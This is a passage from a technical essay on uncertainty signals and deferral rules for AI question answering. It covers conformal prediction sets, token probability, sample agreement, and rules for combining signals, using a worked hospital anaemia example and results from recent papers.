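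The 95% is also an average over possible draws of calibration data, whereas a hospital usually calibrates once and keeps the resulting threshold. With 1,000 calibration questions and an error level of 10%, the true miss rate is typically within about a percentage point of that level. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues subtract $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/(2n)}$ from the error level, where $n$ is the number of calibration questions, so that the true miss rate stays within the original level with probability at least $1-\delta$. To be 95% sure of missing at most 10% of right answers, the hospital would build its sets at a level of 6.1%. For a limit of 5% it would need a level of 1.1%, and with fewer than 600 calibration questions the correction would exceed 5%, leaving no usable error level.

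### The error rate when the set holds one answer

Most deferral rules built on conformal sets answer only when the set holds exactly one answer. The error rate of those answers isn't $\varepsilon$. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues derive it for questions with two possible answers. An empty set always misses the right answer and a two-answer set never does, so all other misses must come from sets with one answer. If the sets miss the right answer at exactly the rate $\varepsilon$,

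$$\varepsilon = P(\text{empty}) + P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one answer})\,P(\text{one answer}),$$

and therefore

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{one answer}) = \frac{\varepsilon - P(\text{empty})}{P(\text{one answer})}.$$

At an error level of 10%, with no empty sets and half the sets holding one answer, this is $0.10/0.5 = 0.20$. One accepted answer in five is wrong, twice the rate you might expect from the term "90% set". That rate equals the threshold for deferring at the hospital's cost ratio of 0.2. As with any selective risk, some accepted answers may be more likely to be wrong than this average.

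With three or more possible answers, a set containing several answers can also miss the correct one. For example, a set containing B12 and folate is wrong for a patient who lacks vitamin B6. Those misses account for part of $\varepsilon$, so the formula becomes an upper bound on the error rate of the one-answer sets.

A hospital can apply the formula to new questions before anyone knows the right answers. If 1,000 new questions at a level of 5% produce 20 empty sets and 600 with one answer, the estimate is $(50 - 20)/600$, or 5%. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues found the estimate noisy at high error levels, where empty sets are common and few answers remain. Their version for split conformal prediction also needs fixing. They put the corrected level (6.1% in the earlier example) in the numerator, but it should be the original 10%, because the argument only bounds the miss rate by that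 level.

This derivation takes the prediction set as given and then calculates the error rate. Other methods, such as *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), set a separate threshold for accepting questions and provide a guarantee intended to cover the accepted ones.

### Why an empty set differs from a large one

Under this rule, the AI defers when the set is empty or contains several answers. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues treat these as different kinds of rejection. A two-answer set means that both answers fit the question (ambiguity), while an empty set means that neither does (novelty). The difference matters to whoever takes over, because a doctor who receives "B12 or folate" knows which two deficiencies the next test has to distinguish, whereas an empty set gives no such lead.

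In *No Need for Learning to Defer?*, Bary, Macq and Petit (2025) interpret empty sets differently. They say an empty set usually indicates an ambiguous case when the score is 1 minus the answer's probability, but indicates extreme confidence under some other scores. These readings are compatible because each follows from a particular score.

An empty prediction set can indicate novelty, ambiguity or confidence, depending on how answers are scored. In one of their experiments, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues scored a case by its distance from the nearest stored case with the same label. A case far from everything in storage fits neither label, so an empty set indicates novelty. With a probability score and a cutoff of 0.6, the set is empty when the model splits its probability evenly between two answers, which indicates ambiguity. An empty set can indicate confidence under Adaptive Prediction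 Sets (APS), a method that scores each answer by the total probability of the answers ranked above it plus a random fraction of its own. If the threshold is 0.9 and the top answer has probability 0.99, that answer's score exceeds 0.9 about 9% of the time, leaving an empty set. If the top answer has probability 0.85, its score can't exceed 0.9, so the set is never empty. Bary and colleagues therefore defer empty sets under the probability score but accept the model's answer under APS, where deferring every empty set would mean deferring some of the safest questions.

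Raising the error level shrinks prediction sets, so two-answer sets become one-answer sets and one-answer sets become empty. The answer rate therefore rises and then falls. In the distance experiment, on a data set of 1,055 chemicals, it did not get above about 40% at any error level.

### What makes a set large or small

Apart from the error level, the score affects set size most. Angelopoulos and colleagues call choosing it the most important decision in applying the method. Wang, Sun and Dobriban compared several scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, using the same model (Llama 3.1 8B) and 95% target. The last column below is calculated from their figures with the formula for one-answer sets.

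| Score | Average set size | Sets with one answer | Error rate among those, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability, with penalties for large sets | 2.60 | 22.1% | 22.6% |
| Probability of the answer | 2.43 | 32.5% | 15.4% |
| Their compromise between small sets and one-answer sets | 2.48 | 41.3% | 12.1% |
| Score aimed only at one-answer sets | 2.63 | 45.6% | 11.0% |

The average set size hardly changes from the first row to the last, but the share of questions the system would answer doubles. A designer who reports only that the sets "hold 2.6 answers on average" leaves out this share, which determines how many questions go to a doctor.

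The score in the last row produces the top answer alone when that answer's probability passes a cutoff, and all four options otherwise. Since a set with all four options can't miss, 11.0% is the actual error rate implied by the 95% target and not just a limit. But this rule is the same as a threshold on point confidence, with the conformal procedure used only to set the threshold.

With the ordinary probability score, set size and point confidence can disagree sharply. *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (Zhang and Bates, 2026) describes such a set as every label whose predicted probability is above one global cutoff. At the hospital's cutoff of 0.07, the anaemia question, with B12 at 0.90 and folate at 0.10, has a two-answer set. A question whose top answer has probability 0.40 and whose ten other answers have 0.06 each has a one-answer set. An AI that defers based on set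 size would answer the second question and defer the first, while one that defers based on point confidence would do the reverse. They disagree because set size depends only on how many answers are above the cutoff, not on how much probability the remaining answers add up to.

Set size also depends on how sharp the model's probabilities are. Calibration partly offsets overconfidence, because the cutoff drops and the sets grow if the model often gives the right answer a tiny probability. But the cutoff drops for all questions together. Suppose a model always gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 and is right on 92% of questions. At an error level of 10%, the cutoff comes from a question the model got right, so it is 0.99 and every set holds one answer. At 5%, it comes from a question the model got wrong, where the right answer may have a probability of 0.001, so every answer with at least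 that probability enters the set. Neither error level identifies the 8% of questions the model gets wrong.

Good performance on other questions can also mask overconfidence on one kind of question. Suppose training has pushed the model's probability for B12 to 0.99 for the earlier group of patients with identical blood results, 40% of whom lack folate. With a cutoff of 0.07, each of these patients gets a set containing only B12, which is wrong for 40% of them. If they make up 5% of the hospital's questions, they account for two of the five percentage points of misses that the guarantee allows, and overall coverage is still on target.

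### Sets drawn from sampled answers

The method described so far needs a list of possible answers to score, and an open question doesn't come with one. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Wang, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to build the list: the system samples answers, groups them as it would for semantic entropy, and treats each group as a candidate. A common score for a candidate is 1 minus the share of samples that gave that answer. The set is then guaranteed to contain at least one acceptable answer at the chosen rate.

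With ten runs and this score, the set is simply every answer that appeared at least $k$ times, where calibration determines $k$. Its size is a coarse summary of sample agreement:

| Split of ten runs | Set size if one run is enough | Set size if two runs are needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 9–1 | 2 | 1 |
| 6–4 | 2 | 2 |
| 5–5 | 2 | 2 |
| 6–1–1–1–1 | 5 | 1 |

When an answer has to appear in only one of the ten runs to enter the set ($k=1$), the 6–1–1–1–1 split has both the highest semantic entropy and the largest set. When it has to appear in two ($k=2$), the same split has the smallest possible set, and the system answers. A conflict between entropy and set size on such a question may therefore result only from the choice of $k$. Agreement between them adds little evidence, because both are computed from the same ten runs.

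Sampling also limits what the set can contain. If the right answer never appeared, no threshold can bring it in. Wang, Kuang and colleagues give the calibration question an infinite score in this case, which leads to a lowest achievable error level of

$$\frac{N}{N+1} \times (\text{share of calibration questions with no acceptable answer among the samples}),$$

where $N$ is the number of calibration questions. If 120 of 1,000 calibration questions have no acceptable answer among their samples, the hospital can't have 95% sets, or even 90% ones. Asking for them only fills each set with everything the model wrote. One way round this is to drop such questions from the calibration data, but Wang, Kuang and colleagues object that this changes the population the guarantee refers to. Drawing more samples helps if the right answer is merely rare. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time,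 the set holds one answer and the rule accepts it.

A better score can add information that agreement between samples lacks. Wang, Kuang and colleagues averaged answer frequency with a measure of how much seeing the question reduces the model's uncertainty about the answer at each layer. They tested this score with Qwen 2.5 7B on trivia questions from TriviaQA, using ten samples per question and an error level of 30%. Compared with a semantic-entropy score, it reduced both the average set size, from 2.46 answers to 1.98, and the share of sets without an acceptable answer, from 22.9% to 19.2%. The method needs access to the model's internal states, which commercial models usually don't provide.

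### What a fixed error level throws away

A conformal set can be read off from a finer quantity, the conformal p-value of each answer:

$$\pi(y) = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as high as } s(x, y)}{n + 1}.$$

The set at level $\varepsilon$ contains every answer with $\pi(y) > \varepsilon$. If six of the hospital's 99 calibration scores are at least as high as folate's 0.90, then folate has a p-value of 0.07. It belongs to the set at a level of 5% and drops out at 7%. On another question the second answer might have a p-value of 0.60. Both questions have two-answer sets at 5%, though folate barely got in and the other answer is a serious rival. (A p-value isn't the probability that the answer is right, and the p-values for a question needn't add up to 1.)

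In *Beyond Prediction-Set Size*, Chau, Zargarbashi and colleagues (2026) tested whether the lost detail helps in selective prediction. One finer score is the second-largest p-value, which is the error level at which the set shrinks to one label. Another is the average logarithm of the set size over all error levels. The researchers tested image classifiers by removing the most uncertain images in steps, from none to 90%, and averaging the accuracy on the remaining images across those steps. The table gives that average in per cent. For set size, it gives the best result from three error levels (1%, 5% and 10%).

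| Images ranked by | CIFAR-100 | Caltech-101 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set size, best of three levels | 86.08 | 95.96 | 84.29 | 87.06 |
| Second-largest p-value | 86.29 | 97.69 | 83.46 | 86.17 |
| Log set size over all levels | 87.31 | 97.82 | 85.14 | 88.07 |
| Top probability | 87.28 | 96.73 | 85.30 | 86.88 |

The second-largest p-value beat set size on two of the four data sets, and the whole-profile score beat it on all four, by 0.85 to 1.86 points. So a fixed error level discards useful information, and sometimes all of it. Chau and colleagues measured how well set size at the 10% level separated ordinary images from unfamiliar ones for one accurate classifier. After they replaced empty sets with the top label, every set held one label, so the AUROC was exactly 0.50, no better than chance.

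But plain top probability, in the last row, did better than the best set size on three of the four data sets. Under the score used here, the second-largest p-value is a rescaled version of the second-largest probability, so the two rank images in the same order, apart from ties. When Chau and colleagues switched to three other conformal scores, top probability beat every p-value summary in all seven test conditions. These tests used image classifiers with a fixed list of labels, and the results may not carry over to sampled text. Still, they give a designer who already has good probabilities little reason to expect a conformal set to order questions better.

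### When a smaller set means more information

The case for using set size to measure the value of extra evidence is stronger. Zhang and Bates consider a system that builds sets twice at the same error level, first from basic information and then with more information added. In the hospital, the addition might be a blood test for methylmalonic acid, which rises when a patient lacks B12 but not when they lack folate. If the average set shrinks from 2.4 answers to 1.6, the question is whether that drop of 0.8 measures the information in the test.

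Zhang and Bates start from a loss that adds 1 for each answer in the set and $1/\lambda$ if the set misses the right one. If the true probabilities were known, the best set would contain every answer with a probability of at least $\lambda$, since including a less likely answer would add more to the expected loss than it removed. A conformal set built with the probability score has the same form. Each value of $\lambda$ defines a measure of information, which is how much the added evidence reduces the expected loss. They prove that the drop in average set size lies between two of these measures, up to terms for the errors in the model's probabilities and for the limited calibration data. Averaging the measures over all $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 gives Shannon's mutual information exactly.

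The interpretation is therefore sound when the model's probabilities are close to the truth and the calibration data are plentiful. With small calibration sets, Zhang and Bates found that blurred or noisy versions of a feature shrank the prediction sets more than the original did, even though a degraded copy can't contain more information than the original. Selecting features by the drop in set size also gives different results from selecting them by Shannon information. On CIFAR-100, a collection of images in 100 classes, the 90% sets averaged 12.7 classes when they selected features by the drop in set size and 13.8 when they used Shannon information.

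All of this concerns averages. It could justify ordering the methylmalonic acid test for patients in general, but it doesn't show that a patient with a two-answer set is at greater risk of a wrong diagnosis than a patient with a one-answer set.

### Deferral rules that use the set

*Robots That Ask For Help* (2023) applies the one-answer rule to robots that take instructions in ordinary language. A language model lists possible next steps as options in a multiple-choice question, and its probabilities for those options are the scores. If the conformal set contains exactly one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person for help. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends the rule to teams of robots. A robot whose set doesn't contain exactly one action can ask the other robots or a user for help.

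In this design, the error level applies to the robot and its helper together. If the helper always picks the right plan when the set contains it, the pair fails only when the set omits that plan, which happens at a rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In the earlier case of two options, a 10% level, no empty sets and half the sets holding one plan, the robot is wrong on 20% of the steps it takes alone, the helper is never wrong, and the overall failure rate is 10%. A designer could truthfully advertise 90% success without disclosing the robot's higher error rate when it acts alone. If the helper is sometimes wrong, the overall success rate falls below 90%.

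Bary and colleagues use the contents of the set as well as its size to choose among fallible experts. Their system answers when the set holds one label. When it holds several, the system looks up each expert's past answers, keeps only the cases where both the expert's answer and the correct label were among those in the set, and picks the expert with the highest accuracy on those cases. If the set held B12 and folate, the system would choose a haematologist who tells the two apart 95% of the time over a general physician who is more accurate overall but tells them apart only 70% of the time.

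The system uses an existing classifier and needs no further training. On HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images in seven classes, Bary and colleagues simulated nine experts, the best of whom was right on 80.6% of the images. Three classifiers working alone were right on 81.2% to 83.9%. With the deferral rule, accuracy rose to 89.6% to 90.8%, and the system deferred 32% to 39% of the images. The strongest method that learns when to defer reached 89.2% to 90.2% and deferred 7% to 15%, partly because it had trained its classifier for longer. That method needed 8,000 labels from each expert, compared with 840 for Bary and colleagues' system.

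On CIFAR10-H, a set of everyday images labeled by people, the learned method reached about 99.6% accuracy, compared with 99.2% to 99.5% for the conformal system. It did so by sending every image to a person, while the conformal system sent 49% to 64% of them.

The rule treats each expert as equally good at all cases of a given class, so it can't account for an expert who misreads lesions on dark skin or struggles with blurred photographs. Bary and colleagues also chose the error level that gave the highest accuracy on held-out images. That is a sensible way to tune a deferral rule, but the level then controls the experts' workload rather than reflecting how many mistakes the hospital is willing to accept.

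## The case for trusting the best signal and the case for deferring on any warning

On 800 of the hospital's 1,000 past questions, token probability and sample agreement either both gave a warning or both gave none. They disagreed on the other 200, so the designer needs a rule for when the AI should defer. It can follow one signal and ignore the other, defer when either gives a warning, or defer only when both do. None of these rules requires training a model. The table shows how each would have performed on the hospital's record.

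| Defer when | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Selective risk | Errors deferred (of 200) | Right answers deferred (of 800) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal warns | 600 | 30 | 5.0% | 170 | 230 |
| Agreement warns | 720 | 42 | 5.8% | 158 | 122 |
| Token probability warns | 680 | 62 | 9.1% | 138 | 182 |
| Both signals warn | 800 | 74 | 9.3% | 126 | 74 |

Only token probability triggers a warning on the anaemia question. The assistant therefore answers the question if the hospital relies on the agreement signal alone or requires both warnings before deferring. Otherwise, it passes the question to the doctor.

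Agreement is the better single signal here. With it, the assistant answers 40 more questions than with token probability and makes 20 fewer errors. It is harder to choose between using agreement alone, deferring on any warning, and deferring only when both signals warn, because the rules that produce fewer errors also produce more deferrals. The best choice depends on how bad an error is.

### Following one signal

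The argument for using a single signal is that a second one mostly repeats it and adds deferrals. If the hospital already defers when agreement is low, also deferring when token probability is low sends doctors 120 more questions, 108 of which the assistant had answered correctly.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from Gabriel and Wang, in *The First Token Knows* (2026). They let a model write its most probable answer once and look only at the first token that carries content, skipping punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". They take the 100 likeliest tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, compute the entropy $H$ and define first-token confidence as

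$$\varphi = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln 100}.$$

The score is 1 when one token has all the probability and 0 when all 100 are equally likely. The idea is that uncertainty about a short factual answer shows up early. A reply to "Who wrote Hamlet?" starts with a name, so if the model's probability is split between two authors, the first token should already show it. The score ranks answers but isn't a probability. For example, an even split between "B12" and "folate" has an entropy of 0.69 and still scores 0.85.

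Gabriel and Wang tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA. They compared first-token confidence with stated confidence and with semantic agreement, the share of ten sampled answers that meant the same as the model's answer. The last column below gives the gain in AUROC from adding semantic agreement to first-token confidence in a logistic regression.

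| Model and questions | Stated confidence | Semantic agreement | First-token confidence | Gain from adding agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, PopQA | 0.632 | 0.874 | 0.887 | 0.017 |
| Mistral 7B, PopQA | 0.701 | 0.775 | 0.842 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PopQA | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.895 | 0.012 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.614 | 0.778 | 0.794 | 0.019 |
| Mistral 7B, TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.724 | 0.727 | 0.045 |
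| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.774 | 0.741 | 0.772 | 0.024 |
| Mean | 0.700 | 0.793 | 0.820 | 0.021 |

First-token confidence averaged 0.820 and semantic agreement 0.793. First-token confidence needs one answer instead of eleven, so generation takes about an eleventh of the compute, before counting the work of grouping samples by meaning for semantic agreement. Its lead was statistically significant in only three of the six cases, and Gabriel and Wang describe the two scores as matching. The scores' correlation ranged from 0.54 to 0.76. Gabriel and Wang conclude that repeated sampling uses much more compute to recover mostly what the first token already shows.

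The extra compute needed for sampling matters a good deal to this argument. Adding agreement to first-token confidence gives a mean gain of 0.021, nearly as large as first-token confidence's mean lead over agreement, 0.027. If sampling took no extra compute, anyone who values that lead should value the gain too. The largest gain, 0.045, came where the two signals were least correlated.

Adding more judges of the same kind may not help either. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) combined several language models as hallucination detectors in three ways. The combinations were steadier than single models, but none beat the best single model on any measure, apparently because the models made the same mistakes.

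Gabriel and Wang caution that their result covers only short English answers from open models with no documents to consult, and may not hold for long answers, other languages, larger models or systems that retrieve text. They didn't test sequence probability or P(True), so another single-pass score might do better. A larger Qwen model judged which answers were right, which could have favoured Qwen. They also warn that the score won't reliably catch false answers the model gives with high confidence. For high-stakes uses, they recommend combining it, as a low-compute first check, with outside sources and human oversight rather than relying on it alone.

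In a case like the hospital's, first-token confidence can also be high when the model is unsure of its answer. "Vitamin B12 deficiency" and "vitamin B6 deficiency" start with the same word, so a model split evenly between them could put nearly all its probability on "vitamin" and score close to 1.

### The best signal changes with the question and the model

In Gabriel and Wang's own results, stated confidence was the worst of the signals tested for Llama and the best for Qwen on the same TriviaQA questions. This complicates the case for picking one signal and keeping it.

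In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) found a larger and more systematic change. They tested twelve open models that read both images and text on five sets of questions about images. The table gives average AUROC by answer length. Kernel language entropy is a variant of semantic entropy that uses graded similarity between answers instead of sorting them into separate groups.

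| Signal | Model runs per question | Short answers | One-sentence answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy in the answer | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(True) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

Token entropy is almost the best signal for short answers but not much better than guessing for long ones, where a single token is weak evidence of whether the whole answer is right. Semantic entropy works less well on multiple-choice questions, because the samples often fall into just one or two groups, which leaves little variation to measure. The average AUROC of P(True) rose with model size, from 0.66 for the smallest models to 0.75 for the largest, while the scores for token entropy and kernel language entropy barely changed. On long answers from the largest models, P(True)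 overtook kernel language entropy, 0.76 to 0.72.

Even Gabriel and Wang's ranking reverses when models reason before answering. In that setting, *The Origins of Stochasticity* (2026) places several methods based on agreement between samples in the top tier and single-pass token scores in the second. One would expect this if the final answer's token probability is conditional on the chain of reasoning and so leaves out uncertainty about the reasoning itself.

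A signal's success on one task is also a poor guide to how well it will work on another. *When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026) measured the entropy of five sampled answers from four commercial models. The entropy had an AUROC of 0.963 on instructions that specified a format, such as listing three colours in a given structure, but 0.680 on maths problems and 0.656 on multiple-choice questions. The best signal can also depend on what the designer wants from it. For GPT-5-mini, *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a method pooling several samples ranked answers best, while a single-pass method was best calibrated.

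A defender of the best-signal rule can reply that the designer should choose a signal for each kind of question. Seifi and colleagues built a system that uses token entropy for answers of up to five words and P(True) for longer ones, with a separate threshold for each of three length ranges. It matched kernel language entropy's average AUROC of 0.74 with two model runs per question instead of eleven. I think this reply is sound where the designer has labelled examples of each kind of question, but it gives no guidance on untested kinds.

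### Deferring on any warning

The case for deferring on any warning rests on the harm of a missed error. If a wrong diagnosis is much worse than an unnecessary call to a doctor, one reason for doubt is enough to defer, even if the other signals show no problem. Medicine has long had the same rule for pairs of diagnostic tests, where the combined result is positive if either test is positive. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* gives the rule's common name, "believe the positive", and calls the opposite rule, which requires both tests to be positive, "believe the negative".

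For high-risk uses, Hobelsberger and colleagues suggest a graded version that takes the larger of two uncertainty scores. One is the negative logarithm of the answer's sequence probability, and the other is the average dissimilarity between the answer and the samples. The scores need a common scale before they can be compared. In the anaemia case, the negative logarithm is 1.05 and the dissimilarity is about 0.1. Because dissimilarity can't exceed 1, the negative logarithm is always the larger score when the sequence probability is below 0.37, and the samples then have no effect on the result. Giving each signal its own threshold, as the hospital does, avoids this problem.

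Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, argues for the any-warning rule in systems that look up documents before answering. Calm samples, on this view, shouldn't override a warning from another part of the system. Julka's system certified an answer as low-risk only if it passed three checks:

- The spread of the sampled answers was in the lower half for that set of questions.
- The retrieved text didn't contradict the answer.
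- A graph of facts built from the documents supported the answer.

Only 86 of 1,117 answers (7.7%) passed. Of those, 91.9% were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Much of that difference comes from which questions passed, because 48 of the 86 belonged to a medical set on which the system was already right 95% of the time. On the other five sets, 31 of the 38 answers that passed were right (82%), compared with 63% of all answers. That is still a clear improvement, though the sample is small.

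One of those sets, PubMedQA, shows how badly the rule can fail when a signal doesn't apply. Its questions are yes-or-no, and the system can't look up "yes" in a graph of facts. The missing check counted as a warning, so none of the 100 answers passed.

Deferring on any warning helps most when each check misses many errors and different checks miss different ones. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), a single run of an automated hallucination check caught 36% to 41% of 59 confirmed hallucinations, while flagging anything that any of three runs flagged caught 71% to 80%. Three independent checks with the same single-run rates would catch 73% to 80%, so the runs behaved almost as if they were independent. The true detection rates are probably lower, because the auditors examined only flagged questions and could not count hallucinations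 that every check missed.

Seifi and colleagues added one overriding warning to their length-based system. They ran the model again with a prompt that allowed it to reply "UNKNOWN", and flagged every question that got this reply, whatever its other score. Alone, this reply was a weak signal, with an AUROC of 0.60, but adding it raised the system's AUROC from 0.74 to 0.79. The share of questions the system could answer with at most 20% wrong stayed at 48%, presumably because most of the errors the warning caught were on questions that already ranked as too uncertain to answer.

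### Deferring only when every signal warns

The opposite rule suits a hospital that has few doctors and where errors do little harm. On the invented record, it halves the number of deferrals, from 400 to 200. Doctors also spend less of their time checking correct answers, because 63% of the deferred answers are wrong, compared with 43% under the any-warning rule. But the assistant gives 74 wrong answers instead of 30.

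Hobelsberger and colleagues tested a graded variant of this rule, CoCoA, which multiplies the two uncertainty scores instead of taking the larger. The product is high only when both scores are high, and it is zero when all the samples match the answer, even if the model gave that answer a low probability. Compared with sequence probability alone, CoCoA raised AUROC by 0.014 on yes-or-no questions and 0.008 on reading comprehension, made no difference on trivia, and lowered it from 0.838 to 0.786 on maths problems. At least for ranking, CoCoA offers little benefit for the ten extra samples it needs per question.

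### How false alarms grow

A false alarm here is a warning about a right answer. Suppose each of $k$ signals has a false-alarm rate of $a$ and they err independently. The rates for the two rules are then

$$\text{any warning: } 1-(1-a)^k, \qquad \text{all warnings: } a^k.$$

When $a$ is 10%, the any-warning rule defers 19% of right answers with two signals, 34% with four and 88% with twenty. False alarms add up even when each signal is very accurate. *Combined multiplex panel test results are a poor estimate of disease prevalence* discusses medical panels that count as positive if any of 20 component tests is positive. If each test wrongly flags 0.25% of healthy people, independently of the others, the panel wrongly flags nearly 5% of them.

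Signals from one language model are unlikely to be independent. For two signals with false-alarm rates $a_1$ and $a_2$, the general formulas are

$$\text{either warns: } 1-(1-a_1)(1-a_2)-c, \qquad \text{both warn: } a_1a_2+c,$$

where $c$ is the covariance of their warnings on right answers. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, uses equivalent formulas, with a separate covariance for the cases that the tests should catch.

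In the hospital's record, token probability flags 22.75% of right answers and agreement flags 15.25%. If the two signals were independent, the any-warning rule would defer 276 right answers. It defers 230 because the false alarms overlap. The signals also overlap on errors, so the rule catches 170 errors instead of the 187 expected under independence. Agreement catches 79% of all errors but only 32 (52%) of the 62 that token probability misses. A second signal that resembles the first therefore adds fewer needless deferrals than an independent one would, but it also catches fewer of the errors the first one misses.

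Under the all-warnings rule, where the AI defers only if every signal warns, false alarms increase when the signals tend to be wrong on the same cases. *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters* gives the example of a chest X-ray that is wrongly positive in 20% of people without the disease and a sputum test that is wrongly positive in 1%. If a diagnosis requires both to be positive, independent errors would give two false diagnoses per 1,000 people, but the number may rise to five if old, healed tuberculosis can set off both tests. On the hospital's record, both signals warn on 74 right answers, compared with the 28 expected if they were independent.

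*Detecting Misbehaviors of Large Vision-Language Models by Evidential Uncertainty Quantification* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested both rules on a 72-billion-parameter model that reads images. One signal measured conflicting evidence inside the model and the other measured missing evidence.

| Flag the answer when | Hallucinations caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict is high | 88.5% | 92.9% |
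| Missing evidence is high | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Both are high | 86.6% | 92.9% |
| Either is high | 92.4% | 92.2% |

The any-warning rule caught the most hallucinations, with no apparent drawback, but it would have caught 98.9% if the signals had missed hallucinations independently. The last column also makes the rule look better than it should, because the reported accuracy figures imply that about 82% of the test answers were hallucinations. Those figures imply that the rule flagged roughly 36% of the good answers. At the same rates, in a hospital where only 20% of answers were wrong, about four in ten flags would be correct.

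### Comparing the rules at the same answer rate

A designer can offset the growth in false alarms by making each signal harder to set off. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* gives the sum of the signals' separate false-alarm rates as an upper bound on the any-warning rule's rate, however the signals depend on one another. Four signals set to 2.5% each therefore have a combined false-alarm rate of at most 10%, but each will catch fewer errors than it would at a looser setting.

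Because the thresholds can be moved, the hospital's table also can't show whether deferring on any warning is a better rule than using agreement alone. The hospital could tighten the agreement threshold until the assistant answered 600 questions instead of 720. If the 120 dropped questions included more than 12 of the 42 remaining errors, agreement alone would have a lower selective risk than deferring on any warning, at the same answer rate.

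Julka made this kind of comparison with the answer rate held at 7.7%. When answers were chosen by the spread of samples alone, 81.4% were right, against 91.9% with the three checks together. The result was closer on a version of the system that retrieved text without the graph, where the rule used only the two remaining checks. Across six sets of questions, the rule left less excess error than the best single signal on three and more on the other three. Four different signals were best on at least one set, and Julka picked the best for each set using results on the same questions, which a designer facing new questions couldn't do.

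## The case for learning the chance of error from all the signals

Following one signal, deferring on any warning, and deferring only on two warnings are all rules that fix in advance what a conflict between signals means. The hospital could instead check how often the assistant was wrong on past questions with the same pattern of signals. The anaemia question has a low token probability and high agreement. The assistant was wrong on 12 of the 120 past questions with that pattern, so its chance of error is about 0.1. This is below the threshold of 0.2, so it should answer.

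On this view, a conflict between signals has its own error rate, like any other pattern of readings. The rate is 5% when neither signal indicates a likely error, 10% when only token probability does, 40% when only agreement does, and 63% when both do. The designer only has to decide whether the pattern's error rate is above the threshold, not which signal to believe.

### Why no rule using the same signals can do better

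Let $S$ be all the signal readings for a question, and let $\eta(S)$ be the chance that the answer is wrong given those readings. As before, a wrong answer costs $L$ and a deferral costs $d$. Among questions that share the same readings, answering costs $\eta(S)L$ on average and deferring costs $d$. A rule that uses only $S$ can't tell these questions apart, so it can't spend less on them than the smaller of the two amounts. (Choosing at random costs something in between.) It spends exactly the smaller amount if it defers when

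$$\eta(S) > d/L.$$

This holds for every possible set of readings, so it also holds on average:

$$\text{average cost of any rule} \ge E[\min(\eta(S)L,\ d)],$$

and the threshold rule reaches this minimum. It is Chow's rule with $\eta(S)$ in place of $p$.

The proof doesn't assume that the signals are independent or well calibrated, because $\eta(S)$ is the error rate among answers with those readings. The simple rules also use only $S$, so none of them can beat the rule based on $\eta(S)$. An extra signal can't raise the minimum cost, because a rule can ignore it. If the doctor can be wrong too, the same argument works with $\eta(S) - q(S)$ on the left-hand side, where $q(S)$ is the doctor's error rate on questions with those readings.

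Nobody knows $\eta(S)$, so a designer has to estimate it from a limited number of past answers. A rule based on a bad estimate can do worse than a simple rule, so the dispute over whether to use a simpler rule is mostly about how good the estimate is.

### Each simple rule is right at some costs

If the hospital's record gives the true error rates, the best policy depends only on the threshold $d/L$:

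| Threshold | Best policy |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Defer every question |
| 5% to 10% | Defer on any warning |
| 10% to 40% | Defer when agreement warns |
| 40% to 63% | Defer only when both signals warn |
| Above 63% | Answer every question |

Token probability alone is not on this list. A system that follows it defers on questions with a 10% error rate and answers questions with a 40% error rate, which is wrong however bad an error is compared with a deferral.

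The next table gives the total cost for the 1,000 questions when a deferral costs 2.

| Defer when | An error costs 4 | An error costs 10 | An error costs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either signal warns | 920 | 1,100 | 1,700 |
| Agreement warns | 728 | 980 | 1,820 |
| Both signals warn | 696 | 1,140 | 2,620 |
| Token probability warns | 888 | 1,260 | 2,500 |

If an error carries a loss of 10, the threshold is the hospital's 0.2 and following agreement gives the lowest overall loss. The overall loss is 12% higher under the any-warning rule and 16% higher under the all-warnings rule. The any-warning rule is best when an error carries a loss of 30, and the all-warnings rule is best when it carries a loss of 4. Two designers could accept the same record but choose opposite rules because they disagree about the harm of an error.

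The record is less exact than it appears in the tables. With 12 errors in 120 questions, a 95% confidence interval for the true error rate runs from about 6% to 17%. This is narrow enough to settle the anaemia question at a threshold of 0.2, but not at 0.1.

### From four patterns to a fitted formula

Sorting readings into "warns" and "calm" loses detail, since seven matching runs and ten matching runs may both count as calm. Finer sorting needs much more data, because four signals with ten levels each make 10,000 patterns, and 1,000 past questions would leave most of them without an example. Designers therefore fit a formula that estimates the chance of error for each pattern using evidence from similar ones.

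Logistic regression is the simplest common choice. It adds up the readings $s_1, \dots, s_K$, each with its own weight, to get the logarithm of the odds of error:

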